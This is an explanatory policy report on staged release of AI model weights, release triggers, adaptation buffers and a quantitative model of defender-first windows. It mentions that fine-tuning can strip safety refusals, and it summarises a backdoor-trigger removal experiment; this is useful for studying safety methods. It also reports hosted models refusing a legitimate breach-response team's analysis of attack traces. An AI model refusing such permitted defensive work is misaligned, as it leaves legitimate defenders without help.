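# Staged Opening, Legal Limits, Quasi-Public Systems and Treaties as Alternatives to Unrestricted AI Development

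## What open, closed and staged access to AI mean

Arguments about who should have powerful artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from two arrangements. In one, anyone able to build an advanced AI model may do so and publish it online for anyone to download. In the other, a handful of companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Four kinds of proposal fall between these: schedules that delay a model's publication and then require it, legal limits on who may build or use a system, systems under partly public ownership or control, and treaties between states. The effect of each proposal depends on what a developer releases when it "opens" a model and what it keeps when it does not.

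### Weights and hosted access

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a program running on specialised chips processes huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts billions of these weights until the model predicts the data well. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) that the code sets a model's structure while the weights store what it has learned. Kimi K3, a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so anyone who obtains them gets most of what that money bought.

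Most users never download the model file. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT or Claude has hosted access, which means the company's servers receive the question, filter it, and run the model to produce an answer. The company can log the exchange, refuse the request, or close the account. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, screens requests in this way for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work. A person who runs a downloaded model avoids these controls because they operate on the developer's servers. That person can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples.

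Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, bases a theory of safe deployment on the difference between a model as information, which people can inspect and copy, and a model as a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information private. Shevlane calls this structured access, and it needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls.

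Shevlane argues against publishing most of the information about an AI system and withholding the dangerous part, because there is no point at which the recipient knows enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get no replies from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the complete chatbot.

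### Why nobody can take weights back

If a developer publishes a model's weights and later learns that the model is good at something dangerous, hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove the file. Removal deters many casual wrongdoers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it does not affect copies on private disks or copies uploaded elsewhere. Flaws are also hard to fix after the weights are published, because people who have downloaded the model may not install the corrected version. A company that hosts its model can fix a flaw once for every user.

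Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this irreversibility as a defining feature of the whole problem. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw them after release. This admission has some credibility because Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

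Delay is attractive because a developer that withholds a model without good reason can still publish it later, but it cannot undo a mistaken publication. In the meantime, though, people who would have used the model well go without it, and a company that promises to publish "later" may never do so.

### The range from closed to open

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) examined how developers released AI systems between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the methods along a gradient with six levels.

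| Level | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps not even know that the system exists | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More at each step, over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Enter requests in an app or website and read the results | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from other software, and sometimes fine-tune at a distance | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
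| Downloadable | Hold, run and alter the weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, with the training data and code as well | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

An application programming interface (API) lets one program call on another. The third and fourth levels differ in convenience, but in both the developer keeps the weights, so both can be called "hosted access". The second level, staged release, is a process rather than a fixed degree of access, because each step reaches more people or releases more of the system. GPT-2 had a staged release and has long been downloadable, but a staged release does not have to end in publication. When a developer sets the steps and the final opening in advance, by a date or by a condition, the staged release becomes a release schedule.

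People often call downloadable AI models "open source" even when they don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. That definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models don't qualify because Meta withholds the training data and training code, and its licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate terms. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted by the institute, calls releasing weights without data or code "open distribution".

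Experts disagree about which AI systems count as fully open. Solaiman included BLOOM, a model that more than a thousand researchers built together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it one step lower because its licence restricts some uses. Nobel and colleagues would judge eight components separately, from chips and data to the people who do the work, instead of classifying the system as a whole. That is probably the right approach for drafting a statute, but access to the weights matters far more than the other components or the licence in determining who can escape a developer's control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Llama, which users allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

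### The dilemma

Giving wide access to AI puts dangerous abilities in the hands of people who will misuse them, but restricting access leaves the power it brings with a few organisations. Solaiman treated this tension as central to every decision about release, and all four kinds of proposal are attempts to reduce it.

The strongest argument for openness concerns dependence. If advanced AI becomes necessary for ordinary work, then workers, small businesses and public agencies that cannot have their own copy of a capable model must rent access to one on terms they do not set. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls this "digital feudalism". The frontier here is the highest capability that any model has reached so far, and a frontier model is one at or near it. A concrete example of the problem came in 2026, when an export-control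 order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, whereas copies on users' own machines would have kept running. Landay sees this as a preview of how governments could use access to closed models as a bargaining chip, with users caught in the middle.

Holding the weights also has more everyday uses. Outside researchers can audit a model without its maker's permission and study its inner workings in ways that a hosted interface does not allow. A hospital can run a model on its own premises without sending patient records to anyone else. Speakers of a language too small to interest a large company can adapt a model to it themselves. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Open weights also help competition. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026)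 describes OpenAI and Anthropic facing cheaper rivals from China that customers can host and customise themselves.

At one byte per number, Kimi K3's weights would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any home computer. Open weights at the frontier therefore make universities, mid-sized firms and governments independent of the big developers well before individuals, most of whom would still have to rent machines. Shevlane raises a different concern, which is that publishing a model lets each user run it but gives them no say in how others use it, so the main beneficiaries may be people who already have power. For example, employees can't put their boss under AI surveillance at work the way their boss can monitor them.

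The case for restricting access to a model's weights is that few of its safeguards survive once people can download them. A hosted model is protected by filters on the server and by its training to refuse harmful requests. The filters aren't included in the download, and fine-tuning the weights on a modest set of harmful examples can remove the refusals. Tse and colleagues cite research in which even fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. After release, the developer also cannot see who is using the weights or for what. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest because the risks spread across borders and nobody can reverse them.

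Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes money and skill, which limits the danger as well as the benefit. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But once one group strips out the safeguards, everyone else can download the altered copy, and people without a data centre can run it on rented cloud computers.

Defenders of openness reply that restrictions need firm evidence of harm. The AI Frontiers commentary argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Later evidence weakens that premise, at least for hacking. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability.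 In September Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai had published the month before, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that conclusion, so its evidence needs checking but shouldn't be ignored. Testers have to measure the marginal risk of each release, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do without it, case by case.

Hardly anyone influential now defends either extreme, and the dispute is mainly over who may have which model, when, and who decides. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia got Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies to back an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights. OpenAI and Google signed some days later but Anthropic did not, according to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Anthropic also opposed a blanket ban, though Masnick thinks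 the conditions it wants would amount to one. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both openness and "controllability" in one speech that month.

### What "unrestricted development" covers

"Unrestricted development" covers two separate freedoms. The first is the freedom to publish, which lets a developer release any weights to anyone without tests, conditions or delay. The second is the freedom to build, which lets a developer train a system of any capability without permission. A company that keeps all its models on its own servers does not use the first freedom but may still make full use of the second.

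Some dangers arise before a model is published. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer stop an AI system. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of open-weight risks because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. If they are right, only rules about building AI can prevent it, because rules about publication will do little. Another danger is concentrated power, where critics worry about a developer that builds a far stronger model than anyone else and keeps it to itself.

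A release schedule only delays publication of a model's weights, while the developer continues building. The developer gives some users early access, then opens the weights on a set date or when a test result allows it. A binding schedule also prevents the developer from keeping the model closed permanently.

Legal limits can restrict either freedom. A government may require a licence to train, publish or use a large model. Under a variant called regulated source, only organisations that meet a public regulator's standards could share code and weights with one another.

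Quasi-public systems change who decides what to build and publish. A laboratory with public owners, funding or duties might build more cautiously than a private firm, or publish more, but its existence does not stop others from building or publishing as they please.

Treaties can restrain both freedoms by committing states to limit what their developers build, share what they have built, or do some of each. They depend on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are complying. They can also cover foreign models that national measures miss. Model weights can be sent abroad as easily as any other file, and Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, so a schedule or licence that binds only American developers leaves those models as available as before.

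## How a release schedule that ends in open weights works

A release schedule must specify what the developer releases at each stage, who receives it, what triggers the next stage, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and what can halt the schedule. Most arguments about schedules concern the trigger, but the other choices matter too, because even a good trigger does little if the developer alone decides whether it has occurred.

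### Stages and decisions

A developer can stage a release by size, publishing the weights of a small version first and larger versions later, or by audience, giving more people access to a single model over time. Staging by audience usually starts with trusted partners, organisations chosen to receive the model early, then moves to hosted access for the public and finally to open weights.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 to progressively wider audiences in August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai offered broader access through an API, and it published the weights once its safety evaluations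 were complete. The licence still requires companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before they offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Two weeks is very short, since Solaiman found that substantial research on a system's effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning security flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor. Z.ai had time to run more tests in those fourteen days, but other companies had hardly any time to fix any flaws those tests revealed.

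Z.ai also decided for itself when the evaluations were complete. A developer in that position has a stake in that decision, and the outsiders who test its model depend on its goodwill. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors the board picked would have less reason to fear losing access after publishing unflattering results. The board could also decide on the final release of the weights, although the report proposed only that it choose the early recipients.

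To decide when to pause a release schedule, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model's weights immediately, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow model, and must suspend the release of a red model until it passes a new evaluation. Once the weights are public, a red rating can only prompt warnings and better defences.

A model can also change zones without any change to its weights, because the acceptable level of risk in this framework depends partly on how well a society can withstand attacks. Better defences can therefore move a model from yellow to green, which makes a delay useful beyond testing if somebody uses the time to build them.

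### GPT-2, the first AI case

In 2019, OpenAI tried releasing a language model, GPT-2, in stages by size. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue a prompt with a page or more of mostly coherent prose. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was publishing only the smallest of four versions because it was worried about fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing.

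| Date in 2019 | Weights in the largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published a technical paper, but withheld the dataset and training code |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four versions and shared the two largest with partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a legal agreement that other organisations could use to share models |
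| November | 1.5 billion | Published a model for detecting GPT-2's text |

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open-weight release, puts the time from GPT-2's announcement to the release of its largest version's weights at 264 days. OpenAI had not fixed that period in advance. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it first described a "staged release" in May. In August it planned to publish the last version "in a few months", but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. OpenAI therefore released GPT-2 in stages without a release schedule, since no date or condition obliged it to finish.

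During GPT-2's staged release, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small gain from the last step made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Staging by size is useful because each version lets researchers estimate what the next one will add, but the estimate is reliable only if the dangerous ability grows smoothly with size.

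A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse but admitted it could not know of every threat.

Outsiders released models as large as GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished its staged release. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion version. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling had used cloud computing worth about $50,000 to do much of the work that OpenAI's delay relied on being difficult. The team argued that anyone with bad intentions could do the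 same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI continued with its stages partly to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release.

So the last two months or so of the delay kept very little from anyone. It is harder to say whether the earlier months helped. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers saw the delay as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt. The lack of visible misuse fits both views, because we would expect it whether the precaution had worked or GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

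OpenAI (2024) wrote in a comment to a US government agency that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish GPT-2 in full. But in 2020 it offered the far more capable GPT-3 only through hosted access, so that it could respond to misuse. Developers that publish weights now rarely wait nine months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists same-day weights for Meta's Llama 3.1, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's own gpt-oss, and an 11-day wait for Kimi K3.

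### Dates, distance and retirement

The simplest way to make the commitment that GPT-2's release lacked is to set a fixed date, such as twelve months after launch. Users and defenders can plan for it, and nobody has to certify anything. But a fixed date doesn't account for how dangerous the model is. Twelve months may be far too long for a harmless translation model and far too short for one that can attack power stations. A developer can also delay the start of the period by calling its product a "preview" for a year, or meet the deadline by publishing a cut-down version that few people want. The schedule should therefore define launch as the first use by any outside customer and identify the exact version that the developer must publish.

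A schedule could also release a model's weights once the model falls a set distance behind the frontier. The 2023 forum post *Thoughts on open source AI* describes a hypothetical world in which the best open model always trails the best closed one by two years. In that world, the closed model runs throughout the economy and monitors for attacks, and the open model isn't capable enough to do serious damage undetected.

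If the distance is a length of time, a model that leads the field at launch opens two years later, as it would under a fixed date, while a model that already trails the leaders can open sooner. If the distance is a gap in test scores, the opening depends on how fast other models improve. Rapid progress would open older models early, when defenders already have the most to cope with. A plateau could keep them closed indefinitely. Both versions are easy to manipulate. Because the frontier includes unannounced models that companies use internally, a developer that wants to keep its weights closed can hide a stronger successor and make the frontier look closer than it is. If the rule uses test scores, a developer in a hurry to publish can also choose tests on which its model does badly.

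If the weights open at retirement, when the developer stops offering a model to customers, the developer loses few sales and people who built their work around the model can keep it. But the timing then depends on the model's commercial value rather than its danger. A company might retire a dangerous model after eight months because a cheaper one does the same work, and the weights would open too early. A company that prefers secrecy could keep selling the old model to a handful of customers indefinitely, or call its replacement an "update". It may well want to, since old weights can reveal methods that its newer models still use. A maximum age would prevent endless postponement, but it would in effect be a fixed release date.

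### Waiting until society is ready

Unlike these triggers, the protocol in *Thoughts on open source AI* makes publication depend on whether it has become safe. It borrows from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the people affected, gives them time to repair it and then publishes. Applied to an AI model, the process has four steps.

1. Evaluators look for serious new harms that the open model would make possible. They must have at least the tools that users will have, including fine-tuning, other software and access to the best closed model.
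2. Somebody discloses those harms to the government, an independent monitor or the organisations at risk.
3. The developer works with those organisations until they can withstand the harms. If the model writes expert-level phishing messages, for example, a reliable detector has to be widely available. If it explains how to make a new pathogen, the authorities might close laboratories that produce DNA without screening their orders.
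4. Once someone certifies that society is robust to the model, the developer may publish the weights. A developer that publishes earlier counts as a bad actor, and might be liable for the harm.

The protocol gives opposite results in the post's two test cases. Meta's Llama 2 probably didn't enable any serious new harm, so Meta could release its weights immediately after evaluation. The weights of a hypothetical model that could provide instructions for turning rocks and air into a black hole could never be released, because there is no defence against a black hole.

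The protocol allows no deadline. If a defence takes ten years, the developer waits ten years. This differs from software security, where the deadline makes the affected company repair its product. The post acknowledges that organisations at risk "could drag their feet forever", which would keep the model closed. It suggests that the government fine companies that are too slow.

A commenter went further, arguing that nobody has a reason to do the defensive work or to certify that the model can be opened, so by default neither will happen. An official who approves a model takes the blame for any later attack and gets little credit for the research it enables. Fines would give the organisations at risk a reason to do the defensive work, but they wouldn't give the certifier a reason to approve the model. The post doesn't name the evaluator, the recipient of the disclosure or the certifier, using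 square brackets and question marks instead. These roles are the hardest parts of the design, and the protocol can't operate without them.

The same commenter objected that evaluators could never rule out every new harm from a model that people can alter and combine with other tools, and that only the largest developers could afford to try. One suggestion in reply was to apply the rule only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That would address the objection about cost, but evaluators would still have to rule out every new harm from the models the rule covers.

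The post's author endorsed the protocol only about 50%, after some 15 hours of thought, mainly because of doubt that evaluators would find all the harms in time. Millions of users will try more things than any test team. A model that is harmless today may also become dangerous when somebody combines it with a stronger closed model released a few months later. The author also guessed that within a few years the protocol might amount to "a ban on open source AI with extra steps", because models would become dangerous faster than anyone could build defences. If harmful abilities arrive slowly, as many supporters of openness expect, the same rule means little more than testing a model and then publishing it. This is a strength, because people who disagree about the future can agree on the rule.

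They would still need to agree on what readiness looks like. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) first defines an outcome, such as resilience to a specific predicted shock, and then identifies the capacities likely to influence it. This is more useful for a trigger than a general "resilience" score because it ties the opening to particular attacks. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested", so a certifier today would mostly be counting the measures taken without knowing how well they work.

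### Adaptation buffers

The protocol assumes that society stays safe while the developer waits. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why that protection runs out. Training the best model costs more each year, but matching any given level of performance gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Keeping a dangerous ability from spreading therefore means controlling more people and more ordinary computers every year. Toner thinks this would fail and would require very invasive surveillance.

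She calls the time between the first sign of a dangerous ability at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, often without using AI. They might train the operators of critical infrastructure, use the best models to build better security software, plan for recovery from large attacks, screen DNA orders, or stockpile protective equipment.

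Developers can lengthen the buffer by publishing weights later, and Toner supports limited delays of this kind. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that it starts sooner. For instance, they can run trials that measure how much a model helps novices to make a biological weapon. A release schedule that only delays publication neglects this earlier forecasting.

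Her argument also shows the main flaw in a distance trigger. A model may trail the frontier by two years and still be able to help a novice attack a power grid, because the level of ability needed is fixed and frontier models reached it some time ago. Tse and colleagues recommend only light checks for models well below the frontier, arguing that these add little to what people can already do. That is reasonable if similar abilities are already cheap and widely available, but a hosted model with good filters doesn't make them widely available. Stronger closed models can help with defence, as Toner accepts, but somebody still has to install the defences.

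A buffer may be too short. Toner expects trouble if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. She does not extend her argument to loss of control, where societies have no comparable experience of adapting. But the no-deadline protocol has the same problems, because one company cannot extend the buffer by waiting once others can build or publish the same ability. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting access becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

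### Small models in place of the large one

A schedule can also end with the release of a different model from the one the developer sells. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want the law to require every laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it one to three months later. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data as the large model, then train it to imitate the large model's outputs, a process called distillation. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights. Anyone could download it under a permissive licence, along with the training scripts and a description of the data. The scheme would be voluntary for a year and compulsory afterwards, with audits, fines and possible suspension of a laboratory's later releases.

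The analog is meant to let outside researchers develop safety methods that also work on the closed original. In one experiment, which shares an author with the proposal, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion weights and found an adjustment that switched it off. They transferred the adjustment to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, where the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. Other researchers transferred similar adjustments from models with 1 billion or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion.

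These results are encouraging, but the larger model was never more than eight times the size of the smaller one. Under the proposal, the original would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog, so the results don't yet cover the size differences the law would involve. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, including three years of hosting, but an analog of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would need at least 14 billion weights. Even several times $92,759 would be trivial beside the cost of developing a frontier model.

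The proposal also gives two different accounts of how capable an analog would be. It cites work in which compression loses less than 2% of a large model's capability to show that small models are useful for research, but it reassures companies and security officials that analogs are too weak to replace the original or help much with misuse. These claims can both be true of different abilities, but someone has to check which abilities survive compression. Laboratories would have to carry out a security evaluation before publishing an analog, but this could delay publication by no more than three months, and the proposal doesn't explain what happens to an analog that fails.

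Analogs would help researchers far more than they would help a hospital or small firm that wants independence from the big developers. For those users, a small copy is useful as an early stage, as it was with GPT-2, but it is a poor substitute for the final stage.

### One model under two triggers

Suppose a company builds a frontier model called Heron, and its testers discover that it can break into the control software of water utilities. In month 0, the company warns the software's makers and gives hosted access to them and to 30 utilities. This begins a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have the model before the public does. In month 3, the company opens hosted access to everyone, with filters that block requests for attacks. In month 6, it publishes a small version for researchers, after checking that it can't carry out the attack.

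If the release date is fixed, the full weights are released in month 12. By then the software makers have repaired the flaws, but only 70% of utilities have installed the repairs. Somebody removes the refusals within days of the release, and the other 30% face attackers who can run Heron without filters. A fixed date can also be too late. If every utility had installed the repairs by month 7, universities and hospitals would have waited another five months unnecessarily.

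Under an adaptation trigger, the weights open when a regulator certifies that 95% of utilities have installed the repairs. In month 12 the figure is again 70%, or perhaps lower, since the utilities have no deadline. By month 18 it is 88%. The rest are small utilities with little money, and they lose nothing from the delay. In month 20 a foreign developer publishes an open model that is just as good at breaking into the same software. Keeping Heron closed now barely protects the utilities, but people who want to use it must still wait because the condition hasn't been met.

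A combined trigger would avoid the worst of both outcomes. In month 12, and every three months after that, the regulator would have to either approve the opening or name the specific attack that still has no adequate defence. If a comparable open model appeared, the regulator would have to review its decision immediately. Heron couldn't stay closed just because the regulator failed to act, though the regulator could still keep a model with the black-hole recipe closed permanently.

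## How long a delay should last

The twelve months in Heron's schedule were arbitrary. Several researchers have tried to calculate how long a delay should last, given that defenders need time and attackers may get the same ability elsewhere. Their answers depend on numbers that nobody has measured properly, but the calculations show which of those numbers matter most, and records from 2026 give rough values for one of them.

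### The race during a defender-first window

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats a defender-first window as a race between defenders and adversaries. On the first day, selected defenders receive the model and start using it to find flaws, write repairs and install them. Capable adversaries, such as a state agency or a rich criminal group, start looking for a substitute at the same time. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the hosted model's answers, buy access through a middleman, or wait for a comparable foreign release. The window works only if the defenders finish installing repairs before the adversaries find a substitute and before the developer opens the weights.

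The calculation uses three numbers: the length of the window in years (t), the rate at which defenders deploy protection (m) and the rate at which adversaries find a substitute (s). Both rates are per year, so the average waits are 1/m for defenders and 1/s for adversaries. If m is 2.5, defenders need 0.4 years on average, or just under five months. If an adversary has several independent routes to a substitute, s is the sum of their rates. For example, if theft would take four years on average, a rival's release two years and independent development five, the rates are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.2. Then s is 0.95, and the adversary gets a substitute after a little over a year on average.

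Commey assumes that both rates stay constant and that the two waits are independent. After u years, the defenders are still working with probability e^(−mu) and the adversaries are still looking with probability e^(−su), so nobody has won yet with probability e^(−(m+s)u). In the next short interval du, the defenders finish with probability m du. Adding up m × e^(−(m+s)u) du over the whole window gives:

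chance that defenders finish first = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The bracketed term is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. Replacing m with s in the fraction's numerator gives the adversaries' chance.

| m | s | Window | Defenders first | Adversaries first | Neither before release |
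|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 30 days | 18% | 7% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | Six months | 60% | 23% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 30 days | 17% | 16% | 67% |
| 2.5 | 2.4 | Six months | 47% | 45% | 9% |
| 2.5 | 2.4 | No limit | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | One year | 11% | 88% | 1% |

Commey's baseline assumes rates of 2.5 and 0.95. At a rate of 2.4, substitutes take five months on average. This is within the range for hacking, where leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months.

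A 30-day window, like the one in the US arrangements of 2026, fails mainly because the defenders haven't finished when it closes. Faster substitutes barely change the result, since most of the time neither side has succeeded by then. Long windows fail because of substitutes. With s = 2.4, extending the window from six months to forever raises the defenders' chance by only four percentage points. In the last row, the defenders are slow and the adversaries quick, so a year of exclusive access achieves almost nothing.

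Once a window lasts several months, faster deployment helps more than extra time. With the six-month window and s = 2.4, the defenders' chance is 47%. Doubling the window raises it to 51%, while doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 66%. A developer with money to spend on safety would therefore do better to pay for repairs than to hold the model back for another six months.

The formula describes one representative deployment, so it doesn't show how many hospitals or utilities are safe. It also ignores faulty repairs and the possibility that a trusted partner leaks the model. The constant rate makes short delays look more effective than they are, because it assumes that a defender who hasn't finished is as likely to finish on the second day as on any later day. Real repairs take several steps, so they are less likely to be finished that early.

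### How fast defenders work

Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, probably has a lower m than 2.5. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of the flaws its models have found in such software that it has reported to maintainers. On 22 May the count was 1,596 reports and 97 repairs, according to a message archived by the security project Openwall (2026). By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 repairs.

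On the generous assumption that all 629 repairs were for flaws on the May list, maintainers repaired 39% of that list in a little over five months, so m is about 1.1. False alarms on the list and repairs that Anthropic missed would raise m somewhat, but a repair protects nobody until users install it. With m = 1.1 and s = 0.95, the defenders' chance is 8% in a 30-day window and 34% in a six-month one.

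Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, gives a much shorter average of two weeks to repair a serious flaw. But that average can only include flaws already repaired, and maintainers had by then repaired just 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Big software companies are better placed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied 13 large US organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. Compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, these organisations more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

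This is the best evidence so far that a defender-first window can work, though it is weaker than the two-thirds figure makes it seem. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so their share fell largely because more flaws were disclosed. The extra disclosures evidently did not help attackers, but it is less clear that defenders repaired many flaws that attackers would have used. Mosk also had no data on whether users installed the repairs.

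### Deadlines can change the speed

The formula treats m as fixed, so a longer window always looks at least slightly better for the defenders. But defenders may work faster if they know the window will close. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) analyses this for individual software flaws. In its model, a public body decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the company that sells the software decides when to release a repair. The company usually releases it later than would be best for society, so the public body should shorten the secret period to get the repair released sooner. A longer period also doesn't always produce a better repair. The software industry now usually publishes a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner.

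The defenders could speed up enough to justify a shorter window. With m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, a six-month window gives them a 60% chance. Cutting it to three months would raise their chance to 65% if it made them work twice as fast, but lower it to 42% if it didn't change their speed.

A deadline can get a company to act when it is putting off the work, but it doesn't help a defender that lacks staff. Several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes. Heron's small utilities are in the same position. A schedule could reasonably set a firm deadline for the software makers and include funding for the utilities to install the fixes.

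### When restriction delays the wrong people

A defender-first window leaves out most defenders. A small hospital or a volunteer programmer outside the selected group also has to wait for a substitute, possibly longer than a foreign intelligence agency. Commey uses λ_D for the rate at which these excluded defenders find a substitute, and proves that restriction gives adversaries a head start over them exactly when the adversaries' rate, s, is larger than λ_D. In the baseline, s is 0.95 per year and λ_D is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and excluded defenders about 17.

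At the same rates, the probability of still having no substitute after one year of restriction is e^(−0.95), or 39%, for a capable adversary and e^(−0.70), or 50%, for an excluded defender. If the model is equally useful to both, immediate release therefore adds more to the defender's expected ability a year later. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. With s = 0.2 and λ_D = 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversary's expected ability as to the defender's.

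The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, is a small example of restrictions hindering defenders. To reconstruct the attack, the response team asked commercial hosted models to analyse its traces. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the team used GLM 5.2, an open model running on its own machines. The incident shows that a hosted model can be unavailable to legitimate defenders when they most need it, even if they have an account, though it doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

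None of this proves that opening is better, because it leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have little money or skill and would hardly ever find a substitute on their own. Opening the weights gives them nearly all of the ability at once. Whether opening is worthwhile depends on how much harm they would do and on the race between the stronger groups.

Commey turns this into a threshold for s, above which opening the weights beats restricting them permanently. Suppose first that capable adversaries could never find a substitute, and work out the net loss to society from opening the model. Divide that loss by the harm these adversaries would do if they had the ability from the start, and call the result θ. In reality they do find substitutes, so restriction prevents only some of the harm. If society discounts future harm at a rate ρ, they still do a fraction s/(s + ρ) of it. Opening wins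 once that fraction exceeds θ, which happens when:

s > ρ × θ/(1 − θ)

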